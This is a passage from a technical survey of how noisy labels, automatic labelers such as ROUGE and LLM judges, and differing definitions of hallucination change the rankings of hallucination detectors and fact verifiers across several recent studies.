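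| Verifier | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | **76.0** (1) | **86.0** (1) | 26.7 (2) |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | **30.9** (1) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 (6) |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 (7) |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 (4) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6) | 81.2 (6) | 7.5 (9) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7) | 79.5 (7) | 10.6 (5) |
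| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8) | 78.1 (8) | 8.2 (8) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9) | 67.2 (9) | 13.5 (3) |

MiniCheck, the only specialized checker in the table, drops from second to fifth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stays first, though its lead over o1 shrinks from 3.3 points to 0.6. Seo and colleagues conclude that label problems can significantly affect rankings, but their table supports a narrower claim, because the eight general-purpose models keep the same order among themselves and all three pairs that change order involve MiniCheck. Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.83.

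About 16% of the items were mislabeled or ambiguous, but Seo and colleagues warn that this figure doesn't describe the original 14 datasets. Before the review, they had used a language model to discard statements that nobody could verify, about 42% of the examples, and had sampled the rest to balance the labels. They also inspected only the 344 items that the models had disputed. The share of bad labels in the original datasets could be higher or lower.

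#### Why the GrayFacts scores are so low

Most of the GrayFacts scores are around 10, whereas tossing a coin would score above 40. Seo and colleagues suggest that the scores are low because the original datasets followed different rules for ambiguous cases. That may be part of the reason, but much of it is how the items were selected. An item could enter GrayFacts only if at least one of the four screening models had contradicted its label. Other language models tend to give the same verdicts as those four, so they tend to contradict the label too.

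A low score on GrayFacts therefore shows mainly that a verifier agrees with the models used to choose the items, not that it handles ambiguity badly. MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score highest, and they are also the strictest of these verifiers whose verdict rates Seo and colleagues publish. Each labels about 56% of the ambiguous statements as supported, while most of the other models label 80% to 90% that way.

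A model's strictness is also easy to change. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, the share of these items that o1 called supported fell from about 86% to 60%, while its score on ClearFacts rose by 3.3 points. Verdicts on these items depend heavily on how much inference the instructions seem to permit.

#### Whether the selection favored language models

As in Atasoy and colleagues' review of news summaries, people reviewed only the labels that a language model had disagreed with. If all four screening models agreed with a wrong label, it stayed in place, and MiniCheck was still marked wrong if it had given the correct answer.

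Seo and colleagues saw part of this problem and left the four models out of the comparison. That prevents the most direct advantage, but the comparison still includes several related models. OpenAI made o1 as well as two of the screening models, and three of the verifiers are based on Llama models.

Belonging to the same family as a screening model doesn't explain the gains well, though. Cleaning raised o1's score by 12.7 points and Qwen2.5's by 12.3, although no Qwen model was used in the screening. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from the same family as one of the screening models, gained only 8.2 points. MiniCheck gained the least, at 7.8.

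Strictness is a better explanation for MiniCheck. Unsupported statements fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose from 872 to 897 even though 159 items were removed from the collection. Most of the corrections must therefore have changed "unsupported" to "supported", which helps verifiers that accept statements readily. The corrections may all have been right, but the review was unlikely to find mistakes that strict verifiers would catch and the four models would not.

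As a rough calculation, if macro F1 averaged over items as accuracy does, removing the ambiguous items alone would turn MiniCheck's lead of 0.7 points over o1 into a deficit of about 1.4. Correcting the 117 labels would account for the other 2.8 points of the final 4.2-point gap. Seo and colleagues did not have to judge who was right to remove the ambiguous items. The removal hurt MiniCheck because it had done comparatively well on them.

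Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating new diagnostic tests. In *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, the researchers retested samples only where the new test and the reference method disagreed, and the measured agreement on positive samples rose to 95.3%. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* is more careful, reporting what the extra tests found but leaving the main performance figures unchanged.

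Benchmark builders could do the same, or have people review a random sample of undisputed items as well. Seo and colleagues decided against a full review because preliminary checks suggested that few undisputed labels were bad. For comparing verifiers, it would be better to let every verifier, including MiniCheck, flag items for review.

Large corrections can also leave a ranking mostly intact. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies image classifiers on a benchmark of pictures that earlier models had got wrong. Selecting pictures this way tends to collect bad labels. Accepting additional correct answers raised the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%, but Kendall's correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.90. Rankings of hallucination detectors could be less stable, because image labels rarely involve disputes over what counts as support.

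### Corrections in the other direction

Cleaning can also make labels stricter. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, relabeled RAGTruth's test answers and found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as before. A language model's verdicts differed from the original labels on 1,546 of the 2,675 answers, and two of the researchers then reviewed those. They counted anything absent from the source as a hallucination, even if it was true. An earlier relabeling of 408 RAGTruth answers, RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865.

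Seo and colleagues also reviewed 100 statements from RAGTruth. They set aside seven as ambiguous, which reduced the number of unsupported statements from 50 to 43. The two teams worked on different units and filtered their items differently, but they also disagreed about what counts as a mistake. Yu and colleagues may count a statement as a hallucination that the original annotators missed, while Seo and colleagues would remove it as debatable. "Corrected" labels can therefore reflect a new definition of hallucination, with the same systematic effect as in the 100-answer example.

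Yu and colleagues used the new labels to test RT4CHART, their own detector, which splits answers into claims and checks each one against the source. It came first on both relabeled sets. On the larger one, it caught 92% of the hallucinated answers, while Vectara's HHEM, the runner-up, caught 61%. Labeling many more answers as hallucinated helps a detector that flags answers readily, so the ranking might differ under the original labels.

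One of their own comparisons reverses between the two sets. RT4CHART needs a language model to judge the claims, and Yu and colleagues tried two:

| Judge inside RT4CHART | F1 on RAGTruth++ | F1 on the larger set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.776 | **0.845** |
| GLM-4.7 | **0.887** | 0.795 |

GLM-4.7 flagged nearly every hallucinated answer in both sets, but more of its flags were false alarms in the larger set. The sets contain different answers as well as different labels, and the larger one includes descriptions of businesses, so we can't attribute the reversal to the labeling alone.

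### TRIVIA+: adding the errors on purpose

Researchers can control for such differences by starting with carefully checked labels and damaging them. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, do this with TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers to questions about supplied texts, some of them very long. Up to six people labeled each sentence for faithfulness, and an answer counts as hallucinated if any sentence does. The dataset comes with four extra sets of labels, each containing a different kind of error:

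| Kind of error | How Chen and colleagues produce it | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | An LLM judge supplies all the labels | About 25% |
| Dissenting worker | They pick annotators at random and adopt all the labels on which those people differed from the final verdict | 15% |
| Dissenting label | They replace final labels with individual dissenting ones, chosen at random | 15% |
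| Random flip | They reverse labels at random | 15% |

The dissenting-worker errors resemble the mistakes of an annotator who misunderstood the instructions, and the dissenting-label errors resemble mistakes that result from poor quality control. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) introduced both methods in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* to create artificial errors that resemble human ones.

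#### Errors in the training labels

Three of the detectors learn from labeled examples. One is an LLM judge with three examples in its prompt, and the second is the same judge with a prompt that an automatic tool has improved. The third is Mistral-7B, a small model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the training set, leaving out the longest 16% of examples. They trained each on damaged labels and tested it on correct ones. These are the F1 scores:

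| Training labels | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | **0.692** | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Weak supervision | not tested | not tested | 0.643 |
| Dissenting worker | **0.692** | 0.675 | 0.638 |
| Dissenting label | **0.685** | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Random flip | **0.687** | 0.656 | 0.631 |

The fine-tuned model loses two or three points with every kind of label error. The two judges' scores barely change, since they are given only a handful of labels. The three rank in the same order in every row that has all three scores.

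Chen and colleagues report no significant difference in harm between label errors that depend on the answer and random ones, although their introduction presents the answer-dependent errors as significantly more harmful. The fine-tuned model has its lowest F1 with random flips. The test set has only 645 answers, so differences of about a point mean little.

#### Errors in the test labels

Chen and colleagues also did the reverse, training on correct labels and testing on damaged ones. This bears more directly on rankings, because for each kind of damage only the answer key changes. They included two detectors that need no training, a plain LLM judge and SelfCheckGPT:

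| Test labels | SelfCheckGPT | Plain judge | Judge with examples | Judge with improved prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.675 | **0.694** | 0.692 | 0.670 | 0.663 |
| Weak supervision | 0.763 | not scored | **0.929** | 0.912 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.678 | 0.680 | **0.682** | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting label | 0.644 | **0.651** | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.612 |
| Random flip | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.613 | 0.607 | **0.620** |

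The labels from the LLM judge have by far the largest effect. They raise the score of the judge with examples from 0.692 to 0.929, although its verdicts haven't changed. The judge that made the labels used the same prompt as the plain judge and had the same accuracy, 74.9%, so the other two judges are variants of it and share many of its mistakes. The judge with the improved prompt trails SelfCheckGPT by half a point with correct labels but leads it by 15 points with these labels.

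The two kinds of human error change the ranking little. They reorder detectors that were already close, such as the plain judge and the judge with examples, whose scores differ by 0.002 when the labels are correct.

Surprisingly, random flips move the fine-tuned model from last place to first. The spread from first to last is only 0.013, so chance could explain it. The choice of cut-off probably also contributed. Chen and colleagues set the cut-offs of the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT to maximize F1 on the test labels in use, while the judges give fixed verdicts. If the fine-tuned model had kept its old cut-off, 15% random flips should have lowered its accuracy from 72.7% to about 66%. It fell to 60.5%, which suggests that the new cut-off flagged many more answers. Flagging more answers also put the eager detector first in the F1 example. On accuracy, the three judges keep their order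 and finish ahead of the fine-tuned model.

Chen and colleagues damaged either the training labels or the test labels, but a real dataset often has the same flaws in both. Chong and colleagues tested that combination on a different task, identifying the parts of speech in tweets. As they added more human-like errors to both sets, the model's measured score appeared to rise, while its score on correct labels fell steadily. The errors followed patterns in the text, so the model could learn them in training and be marked correct for repeating them in the test. A probe or fine-tuned detector could gain on an untrained one in the same way, by learning its annotators' habitual mistakes.

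## Automatic labels that carry a definition of their own

In the TRIVIA+ experiments, replacing human labels with an LLM judge's changed the detectors' scores more than any simulated human error did. Researchers have tested many detectors only on automatic labels. Ielanskyi and colleagues list 14 earlier evaluations of uncertainty-based detectors and similar methods. Only two relied on people to decide which outputs were wrong, while five used ROUGE and five used an LLM judge.

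Each of these programs compares an answer with a reference under some rule, and that rule acts as a definition of hallucination even if nobody chose it as one. Researchers can change the rule while keeping the same answers and detector scores, so any change in the ranking must come from the labels. These experiments are therefore the most direct evidence on whether definitions change how detectors rank.

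### From a reference answer to a label

A typical test on question answering has four steps:

1. A language model answers each question in a dataset such as TriviaQA. For uncertainty-based detectors it also writes extra answers, often ten.
2. The detector scores the main answer without seeing the reference.
3. A separate program compares the main answer with the reference and labels it clean or hallucinated.
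4. Researchers calculate AUROC from the scores and labels, treating the labels as the truth.

The program in step 3 is often ROUGE-L. Its score is an F1 that combines two shares: how much of the answer the longest shared sequence of words covers, and how much of the reference. If the reference is one word and an answer of *n* words contains it, the first share is 1/n and the second is 1, so

ROUGE-L = 2 / (n + 1)

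With the common cut-off of 0.3, a correct answer counts as a hallucination once it is longer than five words. With a cut-off of 0.5, the limit is two or three words, depending on whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as correct.

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) give examples of both kinds of error in *The Illusion of Progress*. One model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and replied in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and it came out in 1813. Only one of those words matches the reference, "1813", so the answer scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. Another model said that a television season had "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". Half the words match, so the wrong answer scores 0.5 and passes at the 0.3 cut-off.

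An LLM judge can follow several different rules. Suppose the question is when *Frankenstein* was first published, and the reference answer is "1818". The table shows how four rules label four possible answers, with ROUGE-L scores in brackets. (Shelley was 20 at the time.)

| Answer | ROUGE-L above 0.3 | Main answer matches | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1818" | Clean (1.00) | Clean | Clean | Clean |
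| "Frankenstein was first published in London in 1818" | Hallucinated (0.22) | Clean | Hallucinated | Clean |
| "1818, when Shelley was 30" | Clean (0.33) | Clean | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| "1820" | Hallucinated (0.00) | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |

All four rules agree on the first and last answers, but no two of them treat both middle answers the same way.

Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, asked GPT-4 whether the model's answer meant the same as the expected one. Valjakka and colleagues classify that prompt, like the ROUGE rules, as a test of reference faithfulness. A judge given such a prompt may compare only the main answers, as in the second column, and accept any additions, true or false. The judge prompt used by Janiak and colleagues includes a worked example that accepts an answer with extra detail about the Iron Man films, but no example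 of a right answer with a false addition.

### The same judges with different instructions

Valjakka and colleagues measured how much a judge's labels depend on the definition in its prompt. They drew 300 questions from three datasets and had three small models answer each one, which gave 900 answers. One person labeled all 900 for factual correctness. A second person labeled 300 of them, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.808.

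Seven LLM judges then labeled the same 900 answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support, and included an instruction to ignore outside knowledge. Another limited the definition to contradictions and false specific details, and explicitly excluded correct details missing from the reference. The kappas below compare each judge with the first human labeler, and each range covers the three answering models. The last two columns pool the published counts for the 499 answers that this labeler marked clean.

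| Judge | Kappa, faithfulness prompt | Kappa, factual prompt | Clean answers flagged, faithfulness prompt | Clean answers flagged, factual prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 to 0.306 | 0.619 to 0.779 | 76% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.194 to 0.530 | 0.626 to 0.770 | 51% | 12% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.389 to 0.592 | 0.601 to 0.686 | 34% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 to 0.740 | 0.706 to 0.764 | 17% | 11% |
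| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.213 to 0.376 | 0.428 to 0.607 | 56% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.378 to 0.567 | 0.496 to 0.623 | 36% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.227 to 0.370 | 0.218 to 0.470 | 43% | 5% |

GPT-5.4 changed the most. With the faithfulness prompt, it flagged 297 of the 300 Mistral-7B answers, including 144 of the 147 that the human had passed. That produced the kappa of 0.021, barely better than chance. Yet GPT-5.4 was arguably following its instructions, since almost any full sentence contains something that a reference of one or two words doesn't support. Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, apparently because it already accepted true additions under the stricter prompt. The study has no human labels for reference faithfulness, so it can't show which of the two applied that definition better.

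The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped on its own. To separate the two effects, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short version of the factual prompt and a version of the faithfulness prompt with a decision tree, and ran all four prompts on GPT-5 mini. The faithfulness prompts reached kappas of 0.409 (short) and 0.305 (with a tree), and the factual prompts reached 0.714 and 0.739. Changing the definition altered about a third of the labels, while adding the tree altered 4% under the factual definition and 10% under the faithfulness definition. The definition therefore explains nearly all of the improvement.

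Llama-3-8B is the exception among the judges. With the factual prompt, it wrongly flagged very few answers but missed 65% of the hallucinated ones, up from 27%. It had followed the rule correctly in a check on six simple cases, including a true addition, but was too weak to apply it reliably to real answers.

Simpler programs did worse than most of the judges. A strict entailment model that compared each answer with its reference flagged 94% of the clean answers. ROUGE-L came closest to the human labels with cut-offs between 0.03 and 0.07, far below the usual 0.3 or 0.5, and even then its kappas were only 0.40 to 0.48. By the formula above, a cut-off of 0.06 accepts a correct answer of up to 32 words when the reference is a single word. But a cut-off that low also accepts many wrong answers that share a word with the reference, so ROUGE labels can be too strict or too lenient depending on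 the cut-off.

Valjakka and colleagues compare labelers and don't rerank detectors, but their counts show that the choice of labeler could make a detector test unreliable. If GPT-5.4 had supplied the faithfulness labels for the 300 Mistral answers, only three would have counted as clean. Every detector's AUROC would have depended on how it ranked those three against the other 297.

### Removing the extra detail

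The explanation so far assumes that judges flag clean answers because of true additions. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol trim the 140 answers that both human labelers had called clean, leaving only the main answer in each. The model could only delete words. For example, it reduced a sentence placing the River Yarra in Melbourne, "the capital of the Australian state of Victoria", to the part that names the city.

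People checked the shortened answers and rejected two. Shortening cut the other 138 from an average of 48 words to 16. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5 mini wrongly flagged 52.9% of the originals and 23.2% of the shortened versions. Forty-five answers changed from flagged to passed, and four changed the other way.

Elaboration therefore caused more than half of these false alarms. Some of the remaining 23.2% may be due to additions left in the shortened answers, since the human checkers confirmed only that the main answer had survived. Others may be ordinary mistakes by the judge.

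Even with the better prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the first human labeler agreed less on long answers. They disagreed with the labeler on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more, and 20% to 23% of answers that the length limit cut off mid-sentence. These cut-off answers made up 29% of the dataset. The two human labelers also agreed less on them, though the drop was smaller.

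This can change detector rankings because many detector scores also rise or fall with answer length. Label errors concentrated in long answers are therefore correlated with those scores, so the noise formula, which preserves the order of detectors, doesn't apply.

### A new leader under new labels

Janiak and colleagues reranked detectors using two sets of labels for the same answers, which Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave to questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open. In the first set, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. For the second, GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the reference and labeled it correct, incorrect or a refusal, with refusals counted as hallucinations.

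The six detectors they tested need no training. Two of them, perplexity and semantic entropy, have come up before. Length-normalized entropy averages the model's uncertainty per token over several answers. EigenScore measures how widely repeated answers spread out in the model's internal activations. LogDet and eRank measure the spread of activations within a single answer. For Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, the AUROCs are as follows, with ranks in brackets:

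| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | **0.925** (1) | 0.678 (2) |
| EigenScore | 0.873 (2) | 0.669 (3) |
| Perplexity | 0.852 (3) | 0.584 (5) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 (4) | **0.729** (1) |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 (5) | 0.645 (4) |
| LogDet | 0.628 (6) | 0.508 (6) |

Semantic entropy rises from fourth place to first, and perplexity drops from third to fifth. These ranks give a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between the two orders. With 3,610 questions, the sampling error of each AUROC is about 0.01, so chance is unlikely to explain either lead.

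Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score falls by 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584. They divide the drop by the lower score; dividing by the starting score gives 31.5%. Guessing scores 0.5, which neither percentage takes into account. Perplexity's advantage over guessing shrinks from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

Under the ROUGE labels, 7.8% of these Mistral answers are correct, compared with 39.0% under the judge's labels, so at least 1,100 answers are labelled differently. Many correct answers were too long to pass the ROUGE cut-off because Mistral often did not follow the instruction to answer as briefly as possible.

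Only the labeling rule changes here, but this isn't a clean switch from faithfulness to factual correctness. Both rules depend on the reference answer. The judge's rule is closest to the "main answer matches" column in the *Frankenstein* table, and it also counts refusals as hallucinations, which the factual definition does not. The result shows that detector rankings can depend heavily on how a program uses the reference answer, but not which detector is best at finding false claims.

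#### Were the judge's labels better?

To decide which labels to trust, Janiak and colleagues had three people assess 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open. They agreed well, with a kappa of 0.799. The judge's labels had an F1 of 0.832 against the human verdicts, and the ROUGE labels had an F1 of 0.565.

Janiak and colleagues write in an appendix that they built the sample from answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so the scores don't estimate how often either is wrong in general. The published recalls also don't fit that description. When two yes-or-no labels conflict, exactly one is right, so the two recalls would have to add up to 1, but both are 0.957. Either the sample also included answers on which the two labels agreed, or the results contain a mistake.

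ROUGE still seems to be the worse labeler at this cut-off, because that also follows from the arithmetic of long answers. But much of the problem is the cut-off itself. Janiak and colleagues tested how well five automatic measures separated the answers the judge labeled correct from the rest. Without a fixed cut-off, ROUGE did better on average than BERTScore, BLEU and two newer measures.

### Counting words as a detector

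If a labeling rule marks long answers as hallucinated, a detector can do well by measuring length. Janiak and colleagues therefore added three trivial detectors: the length of the main answer, the average length of several answers, and how much those lengths vary. The next table compares the best of the three with the best of the six real detectors, for every combination of model and dataset:

| Answers | ROUGE labels: best detector | ROUGE labels: best length measure | Judge labels: best detector | Judge labels: best length measure |
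|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.825 | **0.834** | Semantic entropy, **0.742** | 0.654 |
| Llama, SQuAD | eRank, 0.754 | **0.777** | Semantic entropy, **0.705** | 0.643 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | Semantic entropy, 0.769 | **0.771** | Semantic entropy, **0.832** | 0.754 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | eRank, 0.925 | **0.934** | Semantic entropy, **0.729** | 0.643 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | EigenScore, 0.803 | **0.860** | Semantic entropy, **0.701** | 0.626 |
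| Mistral, TriviaQA | eRank, 0.851 | **0.929** | Semantic entropy, **0.707** | 0.673 |

A length measure beats every real detector in all six rows with ROUGE labels, though only barely for Llama on TriviaQA, and in none of them with the judge's labels. Switching labels also changes the leading real detector in five of the six rows, so the Mistral result on NQ-Open was not an isolated case.

For Mistral on NQ-Open, the plain length of the main answer is the best length measure under ROUGE, at 0.934. Under the judge's labels, it scores 0.634. Length still helps somewhat there because wrong answers tend to be longer. Janiak and colleagues suggest this is because models add material to keep a wrong answer coherent and because one mistake leads to others.

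Some real detectors may be measuring little else. On Mistral's answers, EigenScore has a correlation of 0.89 with length and eRank 0.80, against 0.63 for semantic entropy. For eRank there is a simple mechanical reason. It is calculated as

eRank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

where p_k is the share of the activations' variation that lies in direction *k*. If the variation is spread equally over four directions, eRank is 4. The number of directions can't exceed the number of tokens, so a longer answer has room for a higher score.

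That raises a doubt about the eRank results. Janiak and colleagues expected a low eRank to accompany hallucination, but long answers have a high eRank and are labeled as hallucinated under ROUGE. The score of 0.925 therefore probably comes from treating a high eRank as the warning sign. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers may have used whichever direction fit the labels for each detector. Someone using a detector on new answers has to choose the direction in advance.

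In another test, Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds length but no information. On NQ-Open, the AUROC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 after four repetitions. They don't name the detector, though the starting score matches perplexity's. The claims stayed the same, so the increase can't reflect better recognition of false claims.

#### When worked examples shorten the answers

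If answer length causes the disagreement between the two sets of labels, shorter answers should bring the rankings closer together. Janiak and colleagues also ran the models with five worked examples in the prompt, each with an answer of one or two words. The table gives the share of answers that each rule counts as correct, ROUGE first, and the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the six detectors, calculated from the published scores:

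| Answers | Correct, no examples | Rank correlation, no examples | Correct, five examples | Rank correlation, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 24.2%, 43.2% | 0.49 | 28.1%, 29.2% | 0.83 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 20.2%, 25.0% | 0.49 | 22.0%, 18.3% | 0.71 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 58.8%, 71.1% | 0.89 | 63.7%, 69.4% | 0.90 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 7.8%, 39.0% | 0.54 | 20.9%, 35.8% | 0.43 |
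| Mistral, SQuAD | 5.8%, 25.3% | 0.83 | 16.0%, 22.6% | 0.09 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 29.0%, 64.8% | 0.06 | 53.8%, 69.7% | 0.14 |

For Llama, the examples bring the two rules close together, and the rankings become more alike on NQ-Open and SQuAD. For Mistral, the gap between the rules narrows but stays larger than for Llama, and the rankings remain very different, moving much further apart on SQuAD. With only six detectors, one close pair can shift a correlation a lot, so the individual figures matter less than the contrast between the models.

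The examples also made Llama refuse more often. Its refusals on NQ-Open rose from 139 to 692, and those 692 make up about 27% of the answers the judge labeled as hallucinated. A detector could therefore score higher by recognizing refusals.

### Choosing the rule that suits a detector

Ielanskyi and colleagues compared a wider set of labeling rules. For each rule, they ranked uncertainty-based detectors on the same answers, then calculated Spearman correlations between the rankings. On SQuAD and CoQA, which consists of questions about short passages, the main split in the rankings was between LLM judges and measures that count matching words. ROUGE variants sometimes gave identical rankings because the reference answers were too short for the variants to differ.

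ROUGE-2 and BLEU gave odd results, which Ielanskyi and colleagues traced to widely used software. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU matches sequences of up to four words. The software returns 0 if the answer or the reference has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU. When the reference is a single word, such as "Paris", every answer therefore gets a ROUGE-2 score of 0, and even the answer "Paris" is labeled a hallucination.

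The judges' rankings agreed better with ROUGE-2 and BLEU rankings than with rankings from other ROUGE variants. Ielanskyi and colleagues take this as a sign that judges may be the most reliable automatic labelers. This is weak support, because both measures have a known fault. The human labels collected by Valjakka and colleagues are better evidence, and they support using judges only when the prompt states the intended definition and the judge can follow it.

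With so many rules in use, a researcher could try several and report the one that flatters a new method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this would help. They counted how often each method finished in the top three on question answering, first with results averaged over several judges and then with the most favorable rule for that method. These are seven of the 14 methods:

| Method | Top-three finishes, average of judges | Top-three finishes, most favorable rule |
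|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | **56.2%** | 66.7% |
| G-NLL (improbability of the whole answer) | 37.5% | **68.8%** |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Least probable token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| TokenSAR (weights tokens by importance to the meaning) | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Thirteen of the 14 methods do better when each is scored under the labeling rule that favors it most. Perplexity reaches the top three more than three times as often, and answer length does as well under its best rule as the leading method does under the average of judges. The percentages come from only a few combinations of model and dataset, so small differences between methods mean little. The experiment shows how selective reporting could improve a method's ranking, but gives no evidence that anyone has done it.

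### Averaging over judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose two main remedies. One is to label the answers with several judges, using different models, prompts and sampling runs. A researcher calculates a detector's AUROC separately under each judge's labels and then averages the results:

average AUROC = (AUROC₁ + AUROC₂ + … + AUROC_K) / K

If a detector has AUROCs of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.71 under three judges, its average AUROC is 0.75. Averaging the scores differs from combining the judges' votes into one set of labels and calculating a single AUROC.

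With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's measured AUROC can reach 0.04, an uncertainty of about eight points in either direction. Many of the differences between detectors are no larger than that. Using four judges cuts the standard deviation roughly in half, and using more than about ten reduces it little further. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that all their judging cost only about $40, because a judge needs just a few tokens to answer yes or no.

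Averaging reduces errors that differ between judges, but it can't remove an interpretation they share. If four judges all treat true additions as hallucinations, their average will be a stable measure of faithfulness to the reference, even if the researcher wanted to measure factual correctness. Ielanskyi and colleagues used two prompts. With one, the judge decides whether the answer means the same as the expected answer. With the other, the judge sees the reference as an example and decides whether the answer is correct. An average over both prompts combines two criteria, weighted by how many judges receive each prompt.

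The two prompts gave very different results on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks whose rules a program can check exactly. Many texts can satisfy the same rules, so a correct text may differ greatly in meaning from the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked the detectors using each judge's labels and compared these rankings with the one based on the exact check. The rankings correlated only when the labels came from the largest judges, using the prompt that treats the reference as an example.

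This links a judge's instructions directly to the order of detectors, which the study by Valjakka and colleagues could not do. The task is unusual, though, and the wording of the prompt may matter less in question answering, because most correct answers there at least share their main point with the reference.

### Elo ratings

Ielanskyi and colleagues' other remedy concerns how to combine results from many tests. They borrow the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each combination of language model and dataset is a game between two detectors, and the one with the better score wins. Every detector starts with 1,000 points. If detector A is *D* points ahead of detector B, its expected chance of winning is

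E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

After each game, A's rating changes by 2 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the two detectors have equal ratings, the winner gains one point. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one. Ielanskyi and colleagues draw games at random for 100,000 steps until the ratings settle.

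Elo ratings can compare detectors tested on different but overlapping sets of tasks. They also make it harder to highlight a single good result. But a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.2, and the rating depends on which tests are in the pool. Suppose A beats B on six of ten equally weighted benchmarks. A's rating will settle about 70 points above B's. If a different labeling rule makes B the winner on two of those six, B will lead by about 70 points, although neither detector has changed.

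Ielanskyi and colleagues partly avoid this problem by publishing separate ratings for question answering, code, constrained writing and other kinds of test, as well as an overall rating. The methods rank differently across these ratings, and the researchers conclude that no single method suits every task. Separate ratings for each labeling rule would similarly show how much a detector's ranking depends on the definition of hallucination.

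## Whether the leading detector on one dataset leads on another

The experiments on automatic labels kept the answers fixed and changed only the labels. More often, researchers run the same detectors on several datasets and compare the rankings. The leader usually changes. Different definitions of hallucination may be one reason, but the datasets also differ in their tasks, the models that wrote the answers, the share of errors, the unit labeled and how the errors arose.

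If detector rankings change as much between two datasets that share a definition of hallucination as between datasets with different definitions, a change of leader is weak evidence that definitions affect rankings.

### New leaders without a new definition

Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested six groups of detection metrics on four datasets, but only two, BEGIN and HaluEval, came with labels to score the metrics against. Both concern responses based on supplied knowledge. BEGIN has three sets of dialogue responses, and Kulkarni and colleagues used the dialogue and question-answering parts of HaluEval.

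The first two metrics in the table, Critic and a GPT-4 judge, give yes-or-no verdicts. Critic is an entailment classifier trained on dialogue. For both, the table shows weighted F1, which is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size. The other three metrics give continuous scores, so the table shows the area under their precision-recall curves, which averages precision over all cut-offs. K-BertScore compares meanings, Q² generates questions about the response and searches the source for answers, and the ensemble combines several metrics. Bold marks the leader of each kind.

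| Labeled set | Critic | GPT-4 judge | K-BertScore | Q² | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, CMU | 0.77 | **0.84** | 0.70 | **0.73** | 0.65 |
| BEGIN, Topical-Chat | **0.74** | 0.71 | 0.67 | **0.76** | 0.65 |
| BEGIN, Wizard of Wikipedia | **0.83** | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.56 | **0.96** |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.49 | **0.74** | **0.61** | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.53 | **0.66** | 0.83 | 0.82 | **0.93** |

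Although every row concerns supplied knowledge, three different continuous metrics take the lead in different rows, and the order of Critic and GPT-4 also changes. The GPT-4 judge is the most consistent and has the best average. Critic does well on BEGIN, which resembles its training data, but no better than guessing on HaluEval. Some of the variation in the last three columns may come from differences in the share of errors, because a random detector's area under the precision-recall curve equals the share of positive items.

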